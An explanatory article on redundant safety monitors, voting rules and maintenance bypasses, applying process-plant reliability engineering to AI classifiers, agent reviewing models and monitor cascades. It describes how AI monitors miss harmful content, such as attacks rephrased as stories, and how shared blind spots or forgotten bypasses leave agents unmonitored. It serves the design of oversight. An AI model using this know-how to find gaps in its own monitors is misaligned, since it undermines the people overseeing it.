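# Redundant safety monitors and maintenance bypass modes in AI systems

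## What safety monitors, redundancy and bypasses are

A safety monitor is a component that observes a system and triggers a protective action when it detects danger. The action may stop the system, restrict it or call a person. Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and railways depend on safety monitors, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now put similar ones around their models. For example, a classifier can block a chatbot's reply, much as a switch shuts a valve on an overfull tank.

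Monitors break down, and they also need testing, repair and replacement. Engineers use redundancy to guard against breakdowns, installing two or more monitors for the same danger so that one failure does not remove the protection. They also build in a bypass, which takes a monitor or its protective action out of service for testing and repair while the system keeps running. But a bypass reduces redundancy, and one that nobody removes afterwards is as bad as a broken monitor.

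### From observation to action

When petrol flows from a pipeline into a storage tank, an ordinary control system stops the flow at the planned level. A separate safety monitor acts only if that system fails. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides this kind of protection into three parts. The first is the sensor, in this example a level switch near the top of the tank that changes state when the liquid reaches it. The second is the logic solver, typically an industrial computer reserved for safety, which receives the signal and applies a fixed rule to it. The third is the final elements, which carry out the physical response. For a tank, they isolate the pump and close the inlet valve, according to the trade article *How Logic Solvers Can Cut Costs & Simplify Your Tank Overfill Protection*.

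A demand is an event that requires the monitor to act, in this case the liquid rising past the switch. A channel is one complete path from observation to vote, and a vote is the channel's output for or against the protective action. A system with one switch has one channel and acts on that channel's vote alone. With several switches, the logic solver counts the votes and applies a rule such as two out of three.

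In a chatbot with a safety monitor, the language model produces a reply, and a second model, usually much smaller, takes the text as input before the user sees it. This classifier outputs a number, say between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the text is to belong to a forbidden category, such as instructions for making a weapon. Ordinary software compares the number with a threshold and, if the number is higher, withholds the reply and displays a refusal instead. This monitor has the same three parts, and a demand is any reply that should not reach the user.

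The parallel is weakest at the first step. A level switch responds to a physical quantity whose relation to the danger is known. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors for self-driving cars, drones and robots, describes how engineers turn a safety goal into something a sensor can check. "The robot must not collide with a human" becomes a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures. This method fails for a car that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle, because a laser cannot tell the two apart. A car that stopped for every object would be close to useless, and camera pixels cannot be used to check for collisions until a model has interpreted them. So the monitor has to deal with a learned model, which has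 no complete specification and can be wrong with high confidence. Text poses the same difficulty because no gauge measures whether a paragraph is dangerous.

### The main kinds of AI monitor

Most of the monitors in current AI systems fall into one of these groups:

- Detectors of unfamiliar inputs check whether the images or other sensor data reaching a perception system resemble the data from its training, and raise an alarm when they do not.
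- Input and output classifiers score the requests that users send to a language model, or the text that it produces, and block whatever scores above a threshold.
- Reviewing models examine the next action of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and operating other software), or the reasoning that the agent wrote out beforehand, and hold or flag suspicious steps.
- Offline log review searches the records of past conversations and actions, with software or human readers, for harm that the other monitors let through.

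Offline review comes too late to prevent the first harmful act. It can prevent a repetition and expose faults in the live monitors, so it is closer to a test than to a voting channel.

Learned monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are much less reliable than a level switch. Ferreira and colleagues describe a driving model whose training images had no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the model cannot classify it correctly, and the monitor should detect the problem. A related design checks the operating conditions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a driver-assistance system meant only for motorways, daylight and good weather, which does not operate unless a detector confirms all three using satellite positioning and a camera. But the camera's software makes errors, and these lead to errors in the detector. According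 to the same report, novelty detection is never perfect because a neural network learns only the features that its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from known kinds only in other features, the monitor will not detect it as new.

Ferreira and colleagues prefer to judge such a detector by how many wrong predictions it catches, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones still lead to wrong predictions. By that standard, the published record is mixed. In an earlier study, Ferreira and others re-tested several methods and got unsatisfactory results, although the original papers had reported good figures.

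The survey's most useful distinction for understanding bypasses is between internal and external monitors. An internal monitor is part of the model, such as a network trained both to classify an image and to abstain when its confidence is low. Changing it requires retraining the whole model. An external monitor is a separate component that a different team can build later and replace without changing the model. This makes a bypass possible, because the model can keep running unmonitored while a developer replaces the external monitor.

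### Dangerous, safe, revealed and hidden failures

A monitor's failures can be dangerous or safe. *Failures and Failure Analysis*, a text from the Norwegian university NTNU, calls a failure dangerous if it leaves a device unable to perform its safety function. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, a safe failure pushes the device towards its protective action when nothing is wrong. The result is called a spurious trip. For a classifier, the equivalent is a false alarm that blocks a harmless reply.

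The same failure can be dangerous or safe, depending on the device's job. Lundteigen (2026) points out in *Reliability and Safety Analysis* that a valve that will not close has failed dangerously if the protective action is to close it, and safely if the protective action is to open it.

The second distinction is between revealed and hidden failures. A failure is revealed if automatic diagnostics or normal operation expose it, and hidden otherwise. The standards use the terms "detected" and "undetected". Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

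| | Revealed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | The level sensor breaks and an alarm sounds, but the valve stays open. The classifier stops responding, replies go out unchecked, and an error appears on the operator's screen. | The level switch jams in its normal position. After a faulty update, the classifier gives every text a low score. |
| Safe | A broken wire closes the inlet valve. The classifier stops responding and the software blocks every reply. | One channel is stuck on "danger", but the rule requires two votes, so nothing happens and nobody notices. |

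A classifier that stops responding appears in both rows of the table, and the difference lies in a design choice. In a fail-open design the system carries on when its monitor gives no answer. In a fail-closed design it stops. Plant engineers mostly choose the second for tanks and pipelines: electrical power holds the shutdown valve open against a spring, so a power cut closes it. Lundteigen notes the price, which is more spurious trips, and also that stopping is not everywhere the safe state. A reactor needs its cooling water to keep running after shutdown, an aircraft has to fly on to an airport, and some chemical processes are safer if a reaction runs to completion. (With valves the words can mislead, since a cooling-water valve that "fails open" is doing the right thing. Applied to monitors, they describe the protected system.)

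Hidden dangerous failures matter most because they last longest. Once an alarm reveals a broken sensor, the operator can repair it within hours or stop the plant. But a level switch that jams the day after its yearly test leaves the tank unprotected for almost a year, while everything appears normal. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*, such failures are discovered either in a functional test or when the protection is needed and doesn't work. By Lundteigen's figures, automatic diagnostics typically catch 80 to 99 per cent of the dangerous failures in a safety controller and 70 to 90 per cent of those in sensors, but often none in shutdown valves, which sit still for months with nothing to measure.

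Redundancy and testing both reduce the chance that a hidden failure leaves a system unprotected. A second channel may still work when the first has failed. A proof test, which is a periodic test for hidden failures, lets operators find and repair a failed channel sooner. Neither replaces the other, because two untested channels will eventually both fail, and a single channel tested monthly can still fail the day before it is needed.

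Testing a safety device can leave it unable to work. After fire and explosion struck the Buncefield oil depot in England on 11 December 2005, investigators examined the depot's high-level safety system. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, describes their findings on one make of level switch. A technician tests the switch by raising a lever on its head, which simulates a high liquid level and should set off the alarm. Afterwards the technician has to return the lever to the right position and padlock it there. Otherwise the switch may not work in normal operation, even though it appears to work at the next test. Operators who could not confirm that their switches worked could use close supervision and manual level measurements as compensating measures, which temporarily substitute for missing protection.

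Functional safety standards separate random hardware failures, which come from wear and similar processes, from systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do and disappear only when someone changes the design or the procedure. Lundteigen's example of a systematic failure is a smoke detector that works but is in the wrong place, so it will never detect smoke. Similarly, a classifier that misses harmful requests in some particular phrasing has not broken, and a second copy of it would miss them too. Diversity might help, which means building channels differently so that they are less likely to fail on the same case. For tanks, engineers can combine level sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a float and a radar gauge. It is harder to say whether two AI models ever differ that much.

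The frequency of demands also differs. The standards count a safety function as low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year on average, and most plant shutdown systems qualify. A classifier on a busy chat service probably meets demands every day. Its failures can stay hidden despite these frequent demands, because a harmful reply that gets past it looks to the operator like any other reply until somebody examines the logs, whereas a failed demand at a tank produces a spill.

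### Kinds of bypass

Schneider Electric, which sells safety controllers, says plants use bypasses during start-up, transitions between process states, maintenance, testing, repair and the replacement of faulty instruments. Other names it lists for bypasses include inhibits, suppressions, forcing and bridging. The loose use of these terms hides differences in who disables the protection and why.

In a maintenance bypass, technicians deliberately and temporarily take a channel or protective function out of service for testing or repair, with the control room's knowledge. In a typical case that Lundteigen describes, a technician testing a pressure sensor closes a manual valve to cut the sensor off from the process. The control room inhibits the output of the safety function so that the test does not stop production. The technician then pumps up the pressure in the sensor's tubing to the trip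 point, and the control room checks that the logic solver has registered it. While the inhibit is in place, a real rise in pressure would not trigger that safety function.

An operating bypass temporarily disables a protective function during a phase, such as start-up, when it would trip without cause. For example, a low-flow trip would prevent a pump from ever starting, because the flow is zero until the pump runs. Plant operators use the bypass as part of normal procedure rather than for repairs, and the protection must be restored once the phase is over.

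A forced signal is a fixed value that an engineer types into the logic solver in place of the sensor's reading, usually during commissioning or fault-finding. The sensor is still connected and may be working, but the logic no longer responds to it. A forgotten forced signal is hard to notice because the value on the screen looks normal. A close software equivalent is a line of configuration that makes a monitor return "no danger" whatever its input.

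An emergency override lets the person in command stop a protective action that would do more harm than the danger it guards against. For example, a ship's officer might keep an overheating engine running, sacrificing it to keep the ship off the rocks. There is no time to get a permit, and the decision rests on one person's judgement under pressure.

Schneider Electric notes that the risk any of these adds depends on what harm the hazard could cause and which other layers of protection remain.

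### An agent with three monitors

To compare the options, suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers. The agent works day and night, handling fault reports, editing configuration files and running commands. A demand occurs when its next command would delete customer data or send passwords outside the company. The protective action is to hold the command, suspend the agent and call the engineer on duty.

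The company can run up to three monitors. The first is a classifier that scores each command by itself. The second is a reviewing model, a language model that receives the agent's written reasoning and latest actions. The third is a rule checker, ordinary software that compares commands with a list of forbidden patterns. Each is a channel with one vote. The first two are learned models and may well share blind spots. The rule checker is diverse from both, but it catches only the patterns on its list.

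Suppose the reviewing model now needs an update that will take it out of service for a few hours. The company could suspend the agent, but faults on the servers would then go unrepaired. It could let the agent continue under the other two monitors, and someone would have to decide whether the missing vote counts as "danger", as "no danger" or not at all. Or, as a compensating measure, it could restrict the agent to reading files until the update is finished. Nuclear operators have less freedom. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, wrote in 1980 that when a failure or maintenance removes required redundancy, the operator has a fixed time to act and bring the plant into a safe condition.

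After the update, an engineer tests the new reviewing model by sending it a dangerous command, and it raises the alarm. This shows that the model works, but the test would keep passing even if the agent's commands were still not reaching the model, just as the level switch passed its test with the lever unlocked.

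## How monitors vote, and what a second or third one adds

The company with three monitors on its AI agent needs a rule for when they disagree. If the classifier flags a command as dangerous and the other two monitors do not, the software has to either hold the command or let it run. Plant engineers write such rules as M-out-of-N, or MooN, meaning that the protective action happens when at least M of the N channels (here, monitors) signal for it. A two-out-of-three rule is written 2oo3. For a fixed N, raising M reduces spurious trips but lets more dangers through, and lowering M does the reverse.

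### Four voting rules

A tank with a single level switch uses 1oo1 (one-out-of-one) voting. If the switch jams, nothing closes the inlet valve, and if it sends a false signal, the flow stops unnecessarily.

With two switches, the engineer can choose 1oo2 or 2oo2 voting. Under 1oo2, either switch can close the valve, so the tank loses its protection only if both jam, but a false signal from either one stops the flow. Under 2oo2, the valve closes only when both switches signal. One false signal doesn't stop the flow, but one jammed switch leaves the tank unprotected, so a 2oo2 pair is less safe than a single switch.

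Three switches voting 2oo3 tolerate one failure of either kind. If one jams, the other two can still close the valve, and if one sends a false signal, the other two outvote it. Lundteigen and Rausand give the general rule in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. A MooN group still protects after N − M of its channels have failed dangerously, and it does not trip until M channels have sent false signals. So a 1oo3 group can still close the valve with two switches jammed, but it trips on the first false signal.

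Spurious trips cause problems beyond lost production. Stopping and restarting strains the equipment, start-up is hazardous, and, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out, staff lose confidence in a safety system that keeps raising false alarms. Sometimes the protective action is dangerous, as when an airbag inflates during normal driving.

The refining magazine PTQ (2024) gives illustrative figures for channels that each produce 0.01 false signals a year. A 1oo2 pair trips spuriously twice as often as a single channel, or 0.02 times a year. The rate falls to about 0.0001 for 2oo2 and 0.0003 for 2oo3, because a second false signal has to arrive before anyone has cleared the first. PTQ offers its equations only for comparing voting rules and warns against using them to design a real system.

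### Calculating the probability of failure on demand

The standard measure of how likely a system is to miss a danger is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), averaged over time. The simplest calculation counts only hidden dangerous failures, since operators usually find and repair the revealed ones quickly. Let L be the rate of hidden dangerous failures per hour in one channel, and T the number of hours between proof tests.

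The channel works immediately after a test. The probability that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−Lt), which is very close to Lt when Lt is small. At the next test a technician finds and repairs any failure, and the probability drops back to zero. Plotted over several years, the probability forms a sawtooth. A demand may come at any moment, so the relevant figure is the average probability over the time between tests.

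Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, work out that average for each voting rule:

- **1oo1.** The channel has failed with probability Lt. The average of t between 0 and T is T/2, so the average PFD is LT/2.
- **1oo2.** Protection is lost only if both channels have failed, which has probability Lt × Lt, or (Lt)². The average of t² is T²/3, so the average PFD is (LT)²/3.
- **2oo2.** Protection is lost if either channel has failed, which has probability of about 2Lt. The average PFD is LT.
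- **2oo3.** Protection is lost if any two of the three channels have failed. Three different pairs can do this, and each contributes as much as a 1oo2 pair, so the average PFD is 3 × (LT)²/3, or (LT)².

A channel with L = 10⁻⁶ per hour has one hidden dangerous failure in about 114 years. If it is tested once a year, T = 8,760 hours and LT = 0.00876.

| Rule | Average PFD | Value | Missed demands | Average unprotected time per year |
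|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | LT/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | about 1 in 230 | 38 hours |
| 1oo2 | (LT)²/3 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1 in 39,000 | 13 minutes |
| 2oo2 | LT | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | about 1 in 114 | 77 hours |
| 2oo3 | (LT)² | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1 in 13,000 | 40 minutes |

On these figures, adding a second channel under 1oo2 reduces the PFD by a factor of about 170. Testing a single channel every month instead would give a PFD of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, still 14 times that of the pair tested once a year. Going from 1oo2 to 2oo3 adds a third channel and triples the PFD, but results in far fewer spurious trips.

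The averages in the last column don't show how the lost time is distributed. In almost every year, a 2oo3 group is never down. But Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that when a test finds two of the three channels failed, the group has been down, on average, for the last third of the test interval, or four months here.

### What the formulas assume

The most important assumption is that channels fail independently. In practice, one cause can disable several at once, and the next section shows how much of the gain this removes. In the same example, the formula for 1oo3, (LT)³/4, gives a PFD of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or one missed demand in six million. A number that small is hard to trust, because a shared cause only slightly more likely than that would make it meaningless.

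The formulas also require LT to be small. When LT is 0.00876, replacing the exact expression with Lt causes an error of less than half a per cent. The formulas also require every test to find every hidden failure and leave the channel as good as new, which the lever on the Buncefield switches could prevent. Finally, they require either that repairs take almost no time or that the plant stops during them. A channel that is out for repair changes the voting, as later sections explain.

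A less obvious assumption is that technicians test all the channels on the same day. Squaring the single channel's average gives (LT)²/4, but the pair's average is (LT)²/3, a third higher, because both channels are most likely to be in a failed state at the same time, shortly before the test. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide from an industry body, recommends considering the timing of tests because staggering them lowers the average. If technicians test one channel in January and the other in July, the average falls to 5(LT)²/24, below the square of the single channel's figure.

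The least certain input is usually L. The 61508 Association warns that site conditions can easily make a component's failure rate three times higher or lower than the norm. The PFD of one channel is then uncertain by the same factor, and that of a 1oo2 pair by the factor squared, so the pair's true PFD could be nine times the calculated one even if every other assumption holds.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has longer formulas that include repair time, revealed failures and common causes. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets them out. For 1oo2, the main term is 2L² multiplied by two downtimes, one for a channel and one for the group. If repair is instant, these downtimes are T/2 and T/3, and the term is again (LT)²/3. The short formulas are therefore a special case of the standard's, and are good enough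 to show what a voting rule does.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Each level limits the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for low-demand functions. For functions that act more than once a year, or continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Average PFD (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
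|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The required level depends on the risk that the owner can accept. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the required PFD as the tolerable rate of accidents divided by the rate of demands. Suppose the ordinary controls let the liquid in a tank reach the switch once in ten years, and the owner will accept one overflow in 5,000 years. The PFD must then be no higher than 0.002, which falls in the SIL 2 band. The single switch in the example, at 0.0044, is also in the SIL 2 band, but it would miss the owner's target, allowing an overflow about every 2,300 years.

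The 1oo2 and 2oo3 groups have PFDs low enough for SIL 4, but no supplier could claim that level for them on those figures alone. The PFD has to cover the complete path from sensor to valve, and the PFDs of the parts add up. If three sensors voting 2oo3 close a single valve whose PFD is 4.4 × 10⁻³, the total is about 4.5 × 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the valve. Replacing one sensor with three roughly halves the total, but a fourth or fifth sensor would reduce it very little. The same applies to an AI system in which several classifiers report to one piece of blocking software.

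According to ABB's *SIL Methodology Brochure*, the standard requires limits on the system's architecture and proof of a sound development process, as well as a calculated PFD, as evidence for a SIL. The software company itemis explains that the PFD is not enough because the numerical bands cover random hardware failures, while systematic failures, which include most of a classifier's errors, have no meaningful probability of this kind.

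### Monitors that err case by case

The PFD formulas treat a channel as either working or broken, but a classifier misses some harmful texts even while it is working. These misses do not build up between tests, and more frequent testing does not reduce them, so the calculation uses the miss rate and the false-alarm rate instead of T. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases the monitor lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks.

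Suppose every monitor has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and that their errors are independent. Under 1oo2, a dangerous request gets through only if both monitors miss it, with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. A harmless request gets through only if both pass it, so false alarms rise to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99 per cent. Under 2oo2, both monitors must flag a request to block it, so misses rise to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent, and false alarms fall to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. Under 2oo3, a dangerous request gets through if at least two monitors miss it, with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent.

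| Rule | Dangers missed | False alarms | Harmless requests blocked, out of 1,000,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1oo2 | 1% | 1.99% | 19,900 |
| 2oo2 | 19% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 2oo3 | 2.8% | 0.03% | about 300 |

A chat service might receive a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day. With 1oo2, it would catch 99 of the harmful ones, but only one alarm in 200 would be right. If each alarm took two minutes to check, the service would need more than 80 people checking full time. With 2oo3, it would catch about 97, one alarm in four would be right, and two people could check them all. In this example, majority voting catches more harmful requests than a single monitor and raises fewer false alarms. However, it triples the computing, and these results depend on the monitors making independent errors, which similar classifiers rarely do.

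The assumed rates are not far from measured ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways for Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary language model, instructed to act as a classifier. It missed 8.6 per cent of short attack requests and flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary traffic. But it also flagged 14 per cent of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and missed 21 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A classifier's miss and false-alarm rates depend on what people send it, so it has no single miss rate as a level switch has a failure rate.

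Voting also works badly when the monitors are very unequal. Suppose the rule checker on the company's AI agent misses 70 per cent of dangerous commands, while the classifier and the reviewing model miss 10 per cent each. Under 2oo3 they together miss 13.6 per cent, which is worse than the classifier alone, because a command the rule checker recognises is held only if a second monitor also flags it. If any one monitor can hold a command (1oo3), the miss rate falls to 0.7 per cent. Including the rule checker then has little downside, provided that its list seldom matches a harmless command.

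Engineers of self-driving vehicles use a related arrangement in which duplicate AI components must agree before the system accepts their output. CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, gives the two chips in Tesla's Autopilot computer as an example and lists extra cost and delay as drawbacks. If rejecting the output counts as the protective action, this is 1oo2, since either component can trigger it by disagreeing. The arrangement should catch a faulty chip, but it is much less effective against bad judgement, which identical components share.

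Besides choosing a voting rule, a developer can adjust each classifier's threshold. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a miss, because real attacks are very rare and false alarms affect everybody else. By contrast, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety report on an agent it treated as potentially dangerous in biology, describes biology monitors set to catch as much as possible. OpenAI accepted that they would sometimes block safe uses. I expect a developer's choice of threshold to depend more on its view of the worst case than on any statistic.

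### Cascades

Running three classifiers on every request is expensive, and so is running one large one. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking all traffic with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost of the service. The usual way to save money is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor scores every request and passes most of them immediately. Requests that score above a threshold go to an expensive monitor for a closer check.

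A simple cascade uses 2oo2 voting, so the software blocks a request only if both monitors flag it, and the second monitor checks only the requests that the first has flagged. Suppose the cheap first monitor misses 2 per cent of dangerous requests and flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, while the expensive second monitor misses 10 per cent and flags 1 per cent, as in the earlier example. If their errors are independent, then out of a million harmless requests the expensive monitor checks about 50,000 and the cascade blocks 500, or 0.05 per cent. However, the cascade misses 11.8 per cent of dangerous requests, more than the expensive monitor would miss alone.

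Even if the second monitor were perfect, the cascade would still miss 2 per cent, because the first monitor never passes those requests on. Developers therefore set the first monitor's threshold low, accepting false alarms that use some computing time so that it misses fewer requests.

Each stage added to a cascade misses some cases of its own. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017), which uses cascades to sort advertising space, gives an example with ten stages. Each stage detects 95 per cent of the cases it should and wrongly passes on 52 per cent of the others. The full cascade has a false-alarm rate of 0.14 per cent, but it detects only 60 per cent of the cases it should.

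The first monitor can filter texts by topic and leave a second to judge danger. In the system OpenAI describes, a fast classifier checks only whether a text is about biology, and if it is, a slower reasoning model judges whether it is dangerous. In tests, the classifier found 96 per cent of biology-related content, and the reasoning model found 84 per cent of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately difficult examples. Multiplying the two gives about 80 per cent, but that is not a measured rate for the whole system. The true rate could differ because OpenAI used different test sets and because an obviously dangerous text may be easier to recognise as biology.

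### A cascade on live traffic

The most detailed published figures on how much computing monitors require come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earliest uses one classifier for the user's request and another for the reply. The next uses a single larger classifier that reads both together. The third is a cascade of a small classifier and a larger one. The last replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from numbers the guarded model already produces while it writes.

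| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Traffic reaching the second stage | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | no second stage | 0.073% |
| Single larger classifier | 150 | no second stage | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

Using a probe as the first stage greatly reduces total computation because the first stage runs on every exchange. In the third design, the small classifier used a third as much computation per exchange as the larger one, yet it accounted for about 77 per cent of the total. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

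Anthropic tested the last design on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a trial alongside the live service. At the measured rates, a million exchanges a day would produce 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. Some refusals may have been correct, but harmful requests are rare enough in ordinary traffic that most were probably false alarms. The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is therefore a fair upper estimate of the false-alarm rate.

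Part of the roughly fortyfold reduction in compute, relative to the single larger classifier, comes from newer models and more efficient software rather than the cascade. The third design used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but its updated larger classifier would have used three times less even without a first stage. The probe design refuses slightly more traffic than either of the two designs before it.

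This cascade differs from strict 2oo2 voting in that a strong score from one monitor can outweigh a doubtful score from the other. When the probe escalates an exchange, the software adds the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, and compares the sum with a threshold. Only the probe scores the remaining 94.5 per cent of traffic.

Kramár and colleagues let their probe decide more on its own. It passes everything below a lower threshold, blocks everything above an upper one and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, and consulted Flash less than 10 per cent of the time. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The language model can't correct the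 probe's confident mistakes, including false alarms, because it never sees those cases.

The operator can adjust the width of the band between the two thresholds. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which analyses a similar cascade, describes how a wider band misses fewer dangers but uses more compute, because it sends more cases to the second monitor. On some of the paper's test data, the width hardly affected accuracy because few cases scored near the boundary. Widening the band also doesn't help catch a harmful request that the first monitor scores as clearly safe, unless the band extends down to that score, and by then the second monitor is checking nearly everything.

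## Why duplicated monitors fail together

In the tank example, adding a second level switch reduced the PFD by a factor of about 170, assuming that the two switches fail for unrelated reasons. But the same technician tests both switches, and if he leaves both levers in the wrong position, one mistake removes all the protection. Engineers call this a common cause failure, in which one cause disables several channels together. A flooded cabinet would have the same effect, and so would a design flaw if both switches are the same make.

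### The beta factor

The simplest way to include common causes in the calculation is to assume that they produce a fixed share, beta (β), of each channel's dangerous failures, and that each of them strikes every channel at once. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of monitors for AI agents, defines beta as the probability that a common cause takes out the other channels too. The average PFD of a 1oo2 pair then has two parts:

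PFD = ((1 − β)LT)²/3 + βLT/2

The first part applies the earlier formula for a pair to the failures that remain independent. The second applies the formula for a single channel to the shared failures, because a spare doesn't help when the same cause disables both channels. With the earlier values (L = 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests) and an illustrative beta of 5 per cent, the independent part is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and the shared part is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the PFD rises from 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Adding the second switch now reduces the PFD by a factor of 18 instead of 170.

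| β | 1oo1 | 1oo2 | 1oo3 | 2oo3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

At a beta of 5 per cent, adding a third switch under 1oo3 lowers the PFD by only a tenth, and adding more switches can never bring it below a twentieth of a single switch's PFD. In this example, shared failures contribute more to the pair's PFD than independent ones once beta exceeds about 0.6 per cent. Testing the pair every month would help far more than adding a third switch. It would cut the PFD about thirteenfold, to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, because shared failures would also stay hidden for less time. This holds only if the test reveals the shared failure, and the Buncefield test would not have revealed a misplaced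 lever.

The same floor applies to AI monitors. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered safeguards on generative AI, considers an event of probability γ that degrades all the layers together, and assumes that they otherwise miss independently. The probability that every layer misses is then at most γ plus the product of the individual miss rates. If γ is 1 per cent and each layer misses 10 per cent, this upper bound is 2 per cent for two layers and 1.1 per cent for three, and it stays above 1 per cent even with ten.

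### Programs written separately

Engineers can remove many shared causes of hardware failure by running cables along different routes or buying from two manufacturers. But a second copy of a program repeats every systematic failure of the first. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of the program, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

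In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and then ran on a million more. A 28th program, which had already run on several million cases, supplied the correct answers.

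Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the cases. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

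About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results at a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two ways they can. The same faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. The students had also largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest.

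Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and stressed that voting might still work, though less well than the theory predicts. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway. Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Five coding agents, running 23 models between them, wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given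 size, many programs used the circle through all three, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which two sound programs can outvote. Voting helped much less among the worst 5 per cent, where single programs failed at least 429 times and groups of three at least 419. Those groups failed so often because two of their members had made the same mistake.

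### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had already given a mathematical reason to expect such results. Competent teams might build many different monitors from the same brief, and the difficulty of a request, θ, is the share of these possible monitors that would miss it. Two monitors picked at random both miss that request with probability θ². Averaged over all requests, θ² equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. Independence predicts only the first term, so unless every request is equally difficult, both monitors miss the same request more often than that, even though neither team influenced the other.

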